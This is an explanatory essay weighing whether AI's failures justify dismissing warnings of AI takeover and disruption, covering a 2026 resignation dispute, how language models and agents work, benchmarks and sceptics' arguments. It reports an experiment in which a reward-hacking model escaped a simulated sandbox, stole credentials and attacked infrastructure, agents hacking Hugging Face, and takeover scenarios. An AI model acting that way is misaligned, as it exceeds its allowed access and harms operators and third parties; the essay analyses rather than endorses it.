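# Do AI's failures justify dismissing warnings of takeover and disruption?

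## What is claimed about AI takeover and disruption

An AI takeover is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over decisions or resources and people can no longer take that control back. Disruption, a more familiar prospect, is large, fast change to work, politics or public knowledge caused by AI that people still direct. Researchers, executives and philosophers have warned of both for years. A common reply, the argument from failure, points to what AI demonstrably cannot do and concludes that the warnings can be ignored. Judging this argument requires some understanding of what the warnings claim and what kind of machine they concern. A public quarrel in September 2026 revealed both.

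### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. He wrote that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes this line and much of the rest of his thread.

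Coxon's case was narrower than that line suggests. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure of the race, not fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival. He also said he had left after four months, before any of his shares vested, which counts against the suspicion that he was talking up the company's value.

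Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he rated the risk from current models as low. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that the figure is his own, not the company's. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks backed him and wrote, as TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports, that senior employees are generally more worried.

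The 10% figure is not based on a calculation. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls such percentages guesswork, and that seems right, since nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to estimate a probability. A confident figure near zero would be guesswork for the same reason. The 10% is evidence of how worried some well-placed people are.

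Some critics answered that the technology is too limited for takeover or disruption. *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a column on the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie, argued that language models cannot decide to wipe out humanity, or decide anything else, because they have no mind, memory or model of the world. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that enlarging language models will never produce human-level intelligence. He expects AI to reach the level of a rat, then a dog, before it reaches that of a person, according to the French report *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*.

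Some objections do not depend on AI's failures. LeCun also argues that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution and does not follow from intelligence. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he was asked about the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test AI. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian retelling of a BBC report, says that one of Coxon's former OpenAI colleagues thought his fears were exaggerated because they came with so little detail or evidence. Someone could accept all of these objections and still think AI extremely capable.

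### Three claims that people run together

Talk of AI "destroying" or "upending" society covers at least three claims, and they ask very different things of the machine.

Of these claims, takeover requires the most of an AI system. The system would have to pursue a goal for a long time without human direction, and the goal would have to be one that its operators did not choose or would not approve. It would also have to obtain resources such as money, computing power or access to other people's systems, and keep them while people tried to take them back. Coxon warns of this kind of takeover when he says he expects systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". The system would not need to be conscious. If software changes every password in a power company and nobody can change them back, the effect on the company is the same whether or not the software experiences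 anything. Extinction is a further claim, since a takeover might leave everyone alive.

Coxon does not think existing systems can do this. He told CNN that current models could at worst hack systems and perhaps seriously damage infrastructure, International Business Times Australia reports. He fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the same month that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend that far, according to Financial Express. Big Technology replies that self-improvement remains a research goal and is not inevitable. Both statements can be true, and the takeover claim depends heavily on how soon self-improvement becomes achievable.

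Catastrophe through misuse requires less from AI than takeover does, because people supply the purpose and AI helps them carry it out. The TechCentral.ie column gives autonomous weapons and the easier design of weapons of mass destruction as examples, and attributes the problem in both cases to humans. That is a fair point about blame, but it would not make the weapons less deadly. AI only has to help with a step that the person could not manage alone. An attacker who can recognise a good answer can throw away the bad ones and try again, so a model that fails nine times in ten may still be useful. Errors are a real obstacle for an attacker who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, as a novice in biology often could not. Philip Ball, in a Prospect essay that is otherwise scornful of the extinction warnings, lists help with biological weapons among the real dangers and adds that it could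 prove hard to put into practice.

AI can cause disruption without malice or exceptional ability. It only has to be cheap enough, and good enough at something, for a great many people to use it, even if it does the job less well than the person who did it before. Ball's examples include lost jobs, a public sphere full of machine-made "slop", and the power that companies selling AI gain when a society is infatuated with it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* summarises a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that the way people now use AI is shutting down collaboration and the sharing of information in mathematics. He suspects that the sciences will follow.

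Ball notes that none of these harms requires AI to become powerful enough to displace humanity. He and the TechCentral columnist both reject the takeover story but take disruption seriously. Those positions are consistent, because evidence that AI cannot seize control does not weaken the other two claims. The claims do overlap somewhat, however. A government or a bank might hand its decisions to AI one at a time, with a person approving every step, and eventually find that it no longer has the staff or the knowledge to take them back. That would meet the definition of takeover even though the AI had not seized control.

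### How a language model works, and what makes it an agent

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This process repeats for each token in the answer.

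Pretraining sets the network's adjustable numbers. Developers run the network over an enormous body of writing and, at each position, calculate a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Capturing something of how proofs and chess work helps the network predict the next line of a proof or the next move in a chess record, so it learns a good deal besides grammar. But the penalty measures likelihood and not truth, so a false sentence of a kind that people often write can score as well as a true one. This is one source of hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents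 as fact.

A network with only this training continues documents. To get one that answers questions and solves problems, developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and each attempt gets a score. Some scores come from people and others from an automatic check, such as running code the model wrote. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the winning method, so training can produce methods that appear in no document. The TechCentral columnist compares language models to the cut-up technique, in which a writer rearranges scraps of existing text, but the comparison leaves out this further training.

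Training with rewards can also teach a model to get the score without doing the work. Financial Express describes an August 2026 experiment with a model whose training environment had let it exploit weaknesses in the reward system. In later cyber tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to complete its assigned task. The researchers had built the setting to see whether such things would happen, so the result can't be used to estimate how often they happen in ordinary use. It does show that a system can do harmful things nobody asked for because they help with its task, even without any wish for power.

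An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps. A program gives the model a text list of the tools and how to call them. When the model's output contains a call, the program carries it out, for example by opening a web page or running code, then adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or a limit on time or money is reached. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* says that, compared with a system that only answers questions, an agent that can browse, run code and pursue a task with little supervision has many more opportunities to behave in ways its makers did not anticipate.

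Tools can also make up for some of a model's weaknesses. A model on its own retains nothing between conversations, but an agent can save notes in a file and reread them later. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can use a calculator. It is harder to say whether tools can fix the deeper weaknesses that critics describe, but anyone making an argument about "AI" has to specify whether they mean the model alone or the model with its tools.

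### How people measure what the systems can do

The strongest systems at the start of December 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the model OpenAI chose to compare it with. OpenAI's evidence that Astra is ahead comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare systems. The company claims a lead of 5.5 percentage points on one of them, Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks but Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

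An AI's score depends as much on the scoring rule as on the tasks. Agents' Last Exam has a measure that gives partial credit. A legal benchmark on which OpenAI also reports results gives zero, on its main measure, to any work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. For a test on spreadsheets and financial reports, OpenAI counts only the questions that Astra answered correctly on all five attempts, which came to 62.5%. This standard is severe, since a model with a steady 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all five attempts right only 59% of the time. The same system can therefore look nearly dependable or rather unreliable depending on the rule, and people on either side of the dispute can find a figure that supports their view.

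A score out of 100 gives little idea of how much work a system could take over. The time horizon is an attempt to express ability in more natural units. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, assembles tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software, and times or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then has an AI agent attempt every task, usually several times. Success tends to become rarer as tasks get longer, and the evaluators fit a curve to the results:

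P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human working time for a task, *b* sets how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. A 50% time horizon of two hours therefore means that the fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent itself may take more or less time. Evaluators can read an 80% horizon, which is always shorter, from the same curve. Most of the tasks are tidier than real jobs, and once an agent succeeds at nearly all of them, they provide little information for estimating *h*.

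### "Not yet" and "cannot"

A failed test shows only that a particular system did not do a particular task with the elicitation used, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to get a system to show what it can do. Poor elicitation makes a system look weaker than it is. It is a much stronger claim that a kind of system has an inherent limit, something it cannot do however much people scale it, train it or give it tools. A language model with no internet connection cannot report today's weather, whatever its size, but it can with a browser, so this is a limit of the bare model and not of agents. An example of an inherent limit is that no system can predict a fair coin toss with better than even odds, whatever tools it has.

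A critic who points to AI's failures may be claiming that today's models do not threaten extinction, or that later systems will not either. Coxon and Hubinger, who both give warnings about AI, already say the first claim is true. To contradict them, the critic has to argue that later systems will also fall short, and explain why the shortfall will last.

LeCun makes a claim of this stronger kind, but only about language models and what scaling can do for them. He is building a company, AMI Labs, and expects AI to move towards human intelligence by another route, so even if he is right about language models, he has not shown that AI in general has a limit. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues more broadly that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker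 On AI* that each GPT model has been more intelligent than the one before and that the series will at some point pass human intelligence. Neither argument is conclusive. Pinker's limits also apply to people, who acquired a great deal of power in spite of them, and the GPT models' past improvement does not prove that they will keep improving.

"Dismissal" is also ambiguous. It may mean treating a threat as false, treating it as too unlikely to act on, or leaving it for later. An inherent limit on some ability that a takeover requires would justify treating the threat as false. Evidence that AI lacks the ability for now supports only leaving the threat for later, and only with some estimate of how long the limitation will last. The two sides disagree widely about that estimate. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive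 scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do anytime soon, but in the passage that Talking Points Memo quotes, he still calls the post a plausible first-hand view of dangerous thinking inside the two companies.

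## The argument from AI's failures, premise by premise

Critics seldom write out the argument from failure in full. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects about three dozen objections to worrying about AI. It gives this argument a single line, in a list left for future work: AI cannot even do some basic thing, so it cannot endanger humanity. A fuller version needs four premises.

1. AI systems fail at many of the feats that people credit to them.
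2. They fail because of the kind of system they are, and not because the technology is young.
3. AI takeover, or disruption, would require the abilities that these failures show to be missing.
4. If a threat requires abilities that AI lacks, people can dismiss it.

Conclusion: people can dismiss warnings of AI takeover and disruption.

The argument needs all four premises. If premise 1 is false, there are no failures to reason from. If premise 2 is false, the argument covers today's models but not the later ones that Coxon and Hubinger fear. If premise 3 is false, the failures are irrelevant, since a machine that cannot fold laundry might still be able to break into a bank. Without premise 4, people might still need to prepare for abilities that AI does not yet have.

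Premises 2 and 4 also depend on each other. Few people would dispute premise 4 if the ability is missing because of an inherent limit, but otherwise the premise becomes a judgement about how much risk to accept. Premise 3 is easier for the critic to defend in one respect, because a single missing ability is enough if the threat requires it. But the critic has to establish premise 3 separately for takeover and for disruption, because they have different requirements.

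People make the argument in at least three versions, and they do not all use the same premises.

| Version | Premises used | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| AI is harmless today | 1, 3 and 4 | Current systems are no threat |
| This kind of AI will never be dangerous | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Later systems of the same kind are no threat either |
| The warnings come from people who profit from hype | None directly, though it often borrows 1 and 2 | The word of industry insiders is weak evidence |

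### "AI is harmless today"

Few of the prominent critics extend their scepticism to disinformation. Michael Borella, whose March 2026 essay on the patent-law site Patent Docs is one of the fullest statements of the argument from failure, calls AI-made misinformation a major problem. He notes that people have already used deepfakes and other AI-made content in elections and financial fraud. Philip Ball, in his Prospect essay of October 2026, says malign users could cause havoc, including disinformation. His *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), published a month earlier, lists the use of deepfakes to subvert democracy among the dangers that need urgent legislation.

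Borella's reason for the exemption creates a difficulty for premise 3. He writes that language models produce plausible text whether or not it is true, and he later cites the same failing when he argues that they will not take over. Someone who wants to deceive the public does not need the text to be true, so this failing does not prevent the harm and may make it easier to cause.

An AI researcher from the University of Surrey reaches a similar position in Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*. He argues that the best models still fail at consistent reasoning, long-term planning and factual consistency, and that AI will most probably disappoint people. Yet the systems that worry him most are "incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives". So even sceptics give little support to the claim that today's AI causes no harmful disruption, though Coxon already concedes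 that it poses no threat of takeover.

### "This kind of AI will never be dangerous"

Borella argues that AI has lasting limits. Language models generate likely text, not verified facts, and he argues that they have no way to separate accurate output from errors, so hallucination is part of the design. He thinks extra training and access to documents make models more accurate, but that research offers no credible path to eliminating hallucination. He adds that a model trained on the whole of human writing tends towards the average of it, and so will lack the insight of a great scientist or lawyer.

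Borella also argues that training text is running out and that making models larger brings diminishing returns. Both can change without any change in what a language model is. He writes only that the present approach "may be" a dead end. An inherent limit would have to come from the design, and whether the design has one is a technical question.

In Borella's best-known example, an AI system manages the construction of a nuclear power plant and hallucinates 2% of the time. Over 20,000 decisions, it would make about 400 errors. A run of 100 decisions would be free of errors only 13% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody catches them. Borella concludes that people will have to stay involved wherever a confident wrong answer is worse than no answer, as in surgery or air traffic control.

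The example is a good reason not to hand a reactor to a language model. It is weaker evidence that nobody will, since organisations sometimes adopt systems that are not good enough. It also concerns the ability to run something well, and wrecking a plant takes much less reliability than building one.

An essay in Persuasion attacks the theory behind the warnings more directly. It responds to Andrea Miotti's call in the same magazine for a treaty banning superintelligence. The essay rejects three assumptions that its author finds in such appeals: that intelligence can be measured and compared between people and machines, that AI systems will improve themselves without limit, and that they will form goals of their own.

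On measurement, the author points out that passing a bar exam, largely a test of recall, does not make a machine competent to practise law. This is a good reason not to read too much into benchmarks. But takeover does not require AI to overtake people on a single scale of intelligence. A system much better than people at hacking and persuasion could be dangerous even if it was worse at many other things.

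On self-improvement, the author argues that programs that write programs are not new. Programmers moved from assembly language to Fortran and eventually to plain English, with software doing more of the translation at each stage. The author adds that real processes of improvement eventually level off. Both points are true, but Coxon fears that AI will take over the research, and compilers have never chosen research questions. Yampolskiy replies that levelling off offers no safety if the ceiling is above human ability.

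Richard Seymour gives the fullest defence of the claim about goals in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a language model is a fixed function that runs when someone uses it, and has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers may find it convenient to describe the model as if it had goals, because the description predicts its output in the situations they have tested. In his view, such a "goal" is just a name for a regularity, which cannot cause the model to acquire further goals such as staying switched on.

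Seymour is right that a description that works in tested situations may fail in new ones, and predictions of elaborate machine conspiracies rely on a lot of extrapolation. But a model can be dangerous without having a goal in his sense. In the August 2026 experiment described earlier, a model stole credentials because doing so helped with its task, and the theft is just as harmful if we call the behavior a regularity. Also, an agent that saves notes and rereads them is not a function that starts afresh each time.

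In his Prospect essay, Ball says the real counter-argument concerns framing, not probabilities. He objects that journalists treat people inside the industry as the only experts. He also thinks artificial general intelligence, the industry's term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is an arbitrary collection of measurable, commercially useful tasks. He argues that AI's real successes come from specialised systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. This is a fair criticism of the term as a description of intelligence, but it is less reassuring about the future than it sounds, because a machine that could do most commercially useful tasks would upend the labour market whether or not it counted as intelligent.

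### "The warnings come from people who profit from hype"

Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, makes this case in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, which the news site Zeteo published as a reply to an essay by Nate Soares, who thinks the threat is real. Marx (2026) argues that stories of escaping agents and coming disaster win press coverage and impress investors. He advises readers not to assume that the industry is the most trustworthy guide to where its technology is going, and he sees the companies themselves and their effect on the environment as the greater threat.

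Jacobin calls the pattern "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, and that valuations of that size require an extraordinarily powerful technology. Warnings that AI could end civilisation imply that it can also handle routine work, such as answering customers' emails. Serazio does not conclude that the danger is invented, and a warning that helps sales can also be sincere and correct.

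That careful version is hard to fault, and it shows that little follows from the motive. The bolder version, that the warnings are false because people profit from them, has several problems. Seymour and Ball both think that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Big Technology argues that the warnings are terrible marketing, since they have prompted politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow. The same article acknowledges that individuals who speak out can get podcast appearances and a book deal.

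Profit can also motivate people to play down the danger. Yampolskiy, writing in 2021, expected the AI industry to do this, as tobacco and oil companies had done with the dangers of their products. If profit can explain both alarm and reassurance, a speaker's financial interest does not show which is correct. Some statements do fit the sales explanation particularly well. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* describes AI leaders who seem confident that their own superintelligence will save humanity and that a rival's will destroy it.

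The hype argument is most useful as a reason to discount testimony and ask for other evidence. Talking Points Memo adds that, money aside, most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from, but it cautions against dismissing their warnings by reflex. A critic needs a claim about the machines to get from "this warning helps the company" to "this warning is false". Seymour makes such a claim, a form of premise 2, when he says that language models have no goals.

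### Arguments that do not need AI to be weak

Some objections would survive even if AI worked as well as its makers say. The best known is the Distraction Argument, according to which talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI does now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from newspaper articles and blog posts. Their first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

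- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it leads companies to steer public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to aim their proposals at AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. The conclusion is that the talk does distract from those harms. None of this is about what AI can do. Even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason to think the warnings are false, since an accurate warning can also distract from something else.

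Swoboda and colleagues find most of it unsupported. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data might help people now but do nothing to prevent extinction.

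Their evidence dates mostly from 2023 and 2024, and one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *The Other AIs*, a more recent piece from the other side, published in The Contrarian, complains that talk of what AI might decide to do distracts from its makers' choices, but it also credits the September 2026 scare with getting more lawmakers to take regulation seriously. That counts against the Distraction Argument, though not decisively. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, worries in Prospect that regulators will write rules for an imagined future and neglect existing technology.

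Another objection blames people. Ball reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that in the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Swoboda and colleagues call the general form of this reasoning the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI can threaten humanity only through human carelessness or malice, so reducing those is enough and takeover needs little separate study. They answer that people may have to study takeover to learn which kinds of carelessness matter. And if every disaster counts as human error, the argument's premise is true but gives no guidance.

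Borella also argues that people will push back. Writers are already organising against AI companies and teachers are bringing back oral exams, and he expects regulation to contain AI as it eventually contained broadcasting and nuclear weapons. This resembles what Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, in which humanity has several chances to stop a dangerous system, from declining to build it to switching it off. They doubt that the later chances would help much against a superintelligence, which might manipulate the people in charge. Using Borella's prediction to dismiss the warnings could also undermine it. He says that societies restrain a technology when it causes enough anxiety and harm. If everyone dismissed the warnings, there would be less anxiety, and the restraint might come only after the harm.

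### What it means to dismiss a threat

The meaning of premise 4 depends on what "dismiss" means. It can mean treating a threat as false and giving it no weight in any decision, as the TechCentral.ie columnist does with the idea of a language model deciding to wipe out humanity. It can also mean judging a threat possible but too unlikely to make precautions worthwhile. Borella seems to mean this when he writes that the AI apocalypse is "almost certainly" not coming. Finally, it can mean leaving a threat for later, judging that work on it now would be premature even if the threat is real.

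The case for leaving the problem until later is better than it may sound. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey of the same kind of objection, quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares designing protections against superintelligence to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Another version likens the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. The survey also quotes a reply that, since people are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI, the better comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

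Whether waiting is safe depends on how far away the danger is and how long adequate safeguards take to develop. If the danger is 20 years away and the safeguards take 15 years, people can wait five years before starting. If the safeguards take 25 years, they will be five years late even if work starts now. AI's failures are evidence about how far away the danger is, but they are almost no help in estimating how long the safeguards will take.

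Both surveys are partisan, so they are more useful as lists of objections than as assessments of them. Yampolskiy compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change, although he admits that the evidence about future superintelligence is not as strong. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort objections by the type of mistaken thinking behind them, which assumes that the thinking is mistaken.

### When a small probability is worth acting on

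"Too unlikely to act on" depends on costs as well as on probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000,000 and that precautions costing 100 would cut that loss by a tenth. If the catastrophe happens, the precautions save 100,000. If its probability is *p*, they save 100,000 × *p* on average, which is more than 100 whenever *p* is above 0.001, or 0.1%. In general, precautions pay off on average when

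*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

where *C* is their cost, *L* is the loss and *r* is the share of the loss that they prevent. At a probability of 1%, the precautions in the example are worth ten times their cost. At 0.01%, they are worth a tenth of it. If they prevented only a thousandth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 10%, so a critic can accept that a danger is fairly likely and still reject a precaution that hardly works.

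This makes premise 4 harder to satisfy than it looks. A critic might be 95% sure that AI will never acquire the abilities a takeover needs, and think that even if it did, a takeover would follow only 5% of the time. That critic's probability of takeover would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is above the threshold in the example. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argues that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events, any one of which might fail. If each step were independent and had a 50% chance of happening, a ten-step scenario would have a probability of just under 0.1%, and a nine-step scenario almost 0.2%. But the steps may not be independent, and Yampolskiy objects that breaking one chain leaves the other routes to dangerous AI open.

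Published estimates are mostly well above 0.1%. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites nine forecasters who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. Another study, whose 89 participants included people with strong forecasting records, estimated a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI by the end of this century. In a 2023 survey cited by New Humanist, the median estimate among AI experts was a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years if someone builds superintelligence.

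These figures concern different events, and the 0.1% threshold comes from made-up costs, so the comparison is only an illustration. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher quoted in The Irish Times, thinks the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth, but she takes how widely the estimates vary as a sign that forecasters are clueless.

Her doubt leads to a serious objection, which is that multiplying large enough stakes by a guessed probability can justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an immense reward in return. However little you trust him, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Yampolskiy comes close to this reasoning when he writes that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, seems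 to count against scepticism. If the possible loss were infinite, every precaution would be justified, however absurd or expensive. The Persuasion essay points out that the same infinite stakes could also justify building AI as fast as possible, since it might save humanity from a pandemic or an asteroid.

One reply is to keep the stakes finite and check whether the case for acting still depends on a minuscule probability. In the example above, it does not. One in a thousand is small, but householders sensibly insure against fires that most of them will never have. Another reply is to test a decision against the whole range of estimates instead of choosing one. The precautions in the example are worth taking at both 0.38% and 30.5%, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of 80 could still agree to take them. This second reply fails if the true probability is below the threshold, as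 a convinced sceptic will say it is, but some precautions are worth taking anyway. A better-sealed sandbox would have been useful in July 2026 whatever the chance of extinction.

Neither reply justifies every proposed safety measure. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. *C* should include these harms and the benefits lost under a ban on advanced AI, as well as the money spent. If *C* were 50,000 instead of 100 and the measure still prevented a tenth of the loss, it would be worth taking only if the catastrophe were more likely than not.

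## What debunked feats and failed tests prove

Premise 1 of the argument from failure is that AI systems fail at many of the feats people credit to them. Critics can support it with plenty of announced achievements that turned out to be less impressive than claimed, and plenty of tests that AI systems failed. But neither kind of evidence proves as much about what AI can do as it may seem to.

### The Erdős problems

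The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how Sellke's modest wording turned into Weil's larger claim.

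Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. Weil deleted the post. On Bloom's site, The Decoder explains, "open" means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which was useful because Bloom had missed them, but it had not proved anything new.

The episode is a good reason to distrust company announcements, but it is poor evidence about whether GPT-5 could prove new theorems. Weil's post seemed to give a reason to think it could, and Bloom's correction removed that reason, leaving everyone roughly where they had been before the post. Nobody had reported that GPT-5 tried to prove the ten results and failed. The correction counts against the ability only indirectly, in that a company with a real proof would probably have announced that instead.

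In May 2026, OpenAI did have a real proof. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that a certain square grid comes close to the maximum. An unreleased OpenAI model found an arrangement that beats the grid, gaining about 1% more pairs over it each time the number of points doubles. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof. Bloom, one of the nine, had put the problem on his list of top ten Erdős problems a month earlier. He credited the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and command of a vast range of techniques. The model was not GPT-5, so the result does not vindicate Weil. But anyone who took Bloom's October correction as a verdict on AI in general would have been proved wrong within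 seven months.

One verified success shows that an ability exists, but not how often it works. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator", because companies do not disclose what their models tried and failed to solve. Their benchmark, built for the research institute Epoch AI, fixes the set of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he judged were each worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

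Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra solved three more in extra attempts, some with bigger budgets. On 56 of the remaining conjectures, all 172 of its completed attempts failed, counting the benchmark run. The best model tested therefore did something remarkable on five conjectures but failed on most of the others.

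One of Astra's recorded failures was actually a success. During the official run, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high, and let the attempts run longer than intended. The true cost was $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score. That was the right decision under their rules, but a zero in the table may therefore mean only that the model did not solve the problem within $300.

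By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's running record, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Astra had failed to solve 12 of those in any of Epoch's attempts. Many of the solutions came from a set of more than 700 AI-written papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to its agents and claims to have solved 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI has not published which problems the agents failed to solve, and only 127 of the solutions come with machine-checkable proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had a Lean proof. More of the unchecked results may need correction, but that would not invalidate the checked ones.

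### The disputed enzyme

The biology claim Anthropic made in September 2026 is harder to settle because no software can check it. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short repeated sequences next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

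Anthropic conceded that it did not know what the enzyme system does, that people carried out all the laboratory experiments, and that other scientists had not yet reviewed the results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic says Claude's contribution was to recognise that the repeats and a further protein were parts of a larger system.

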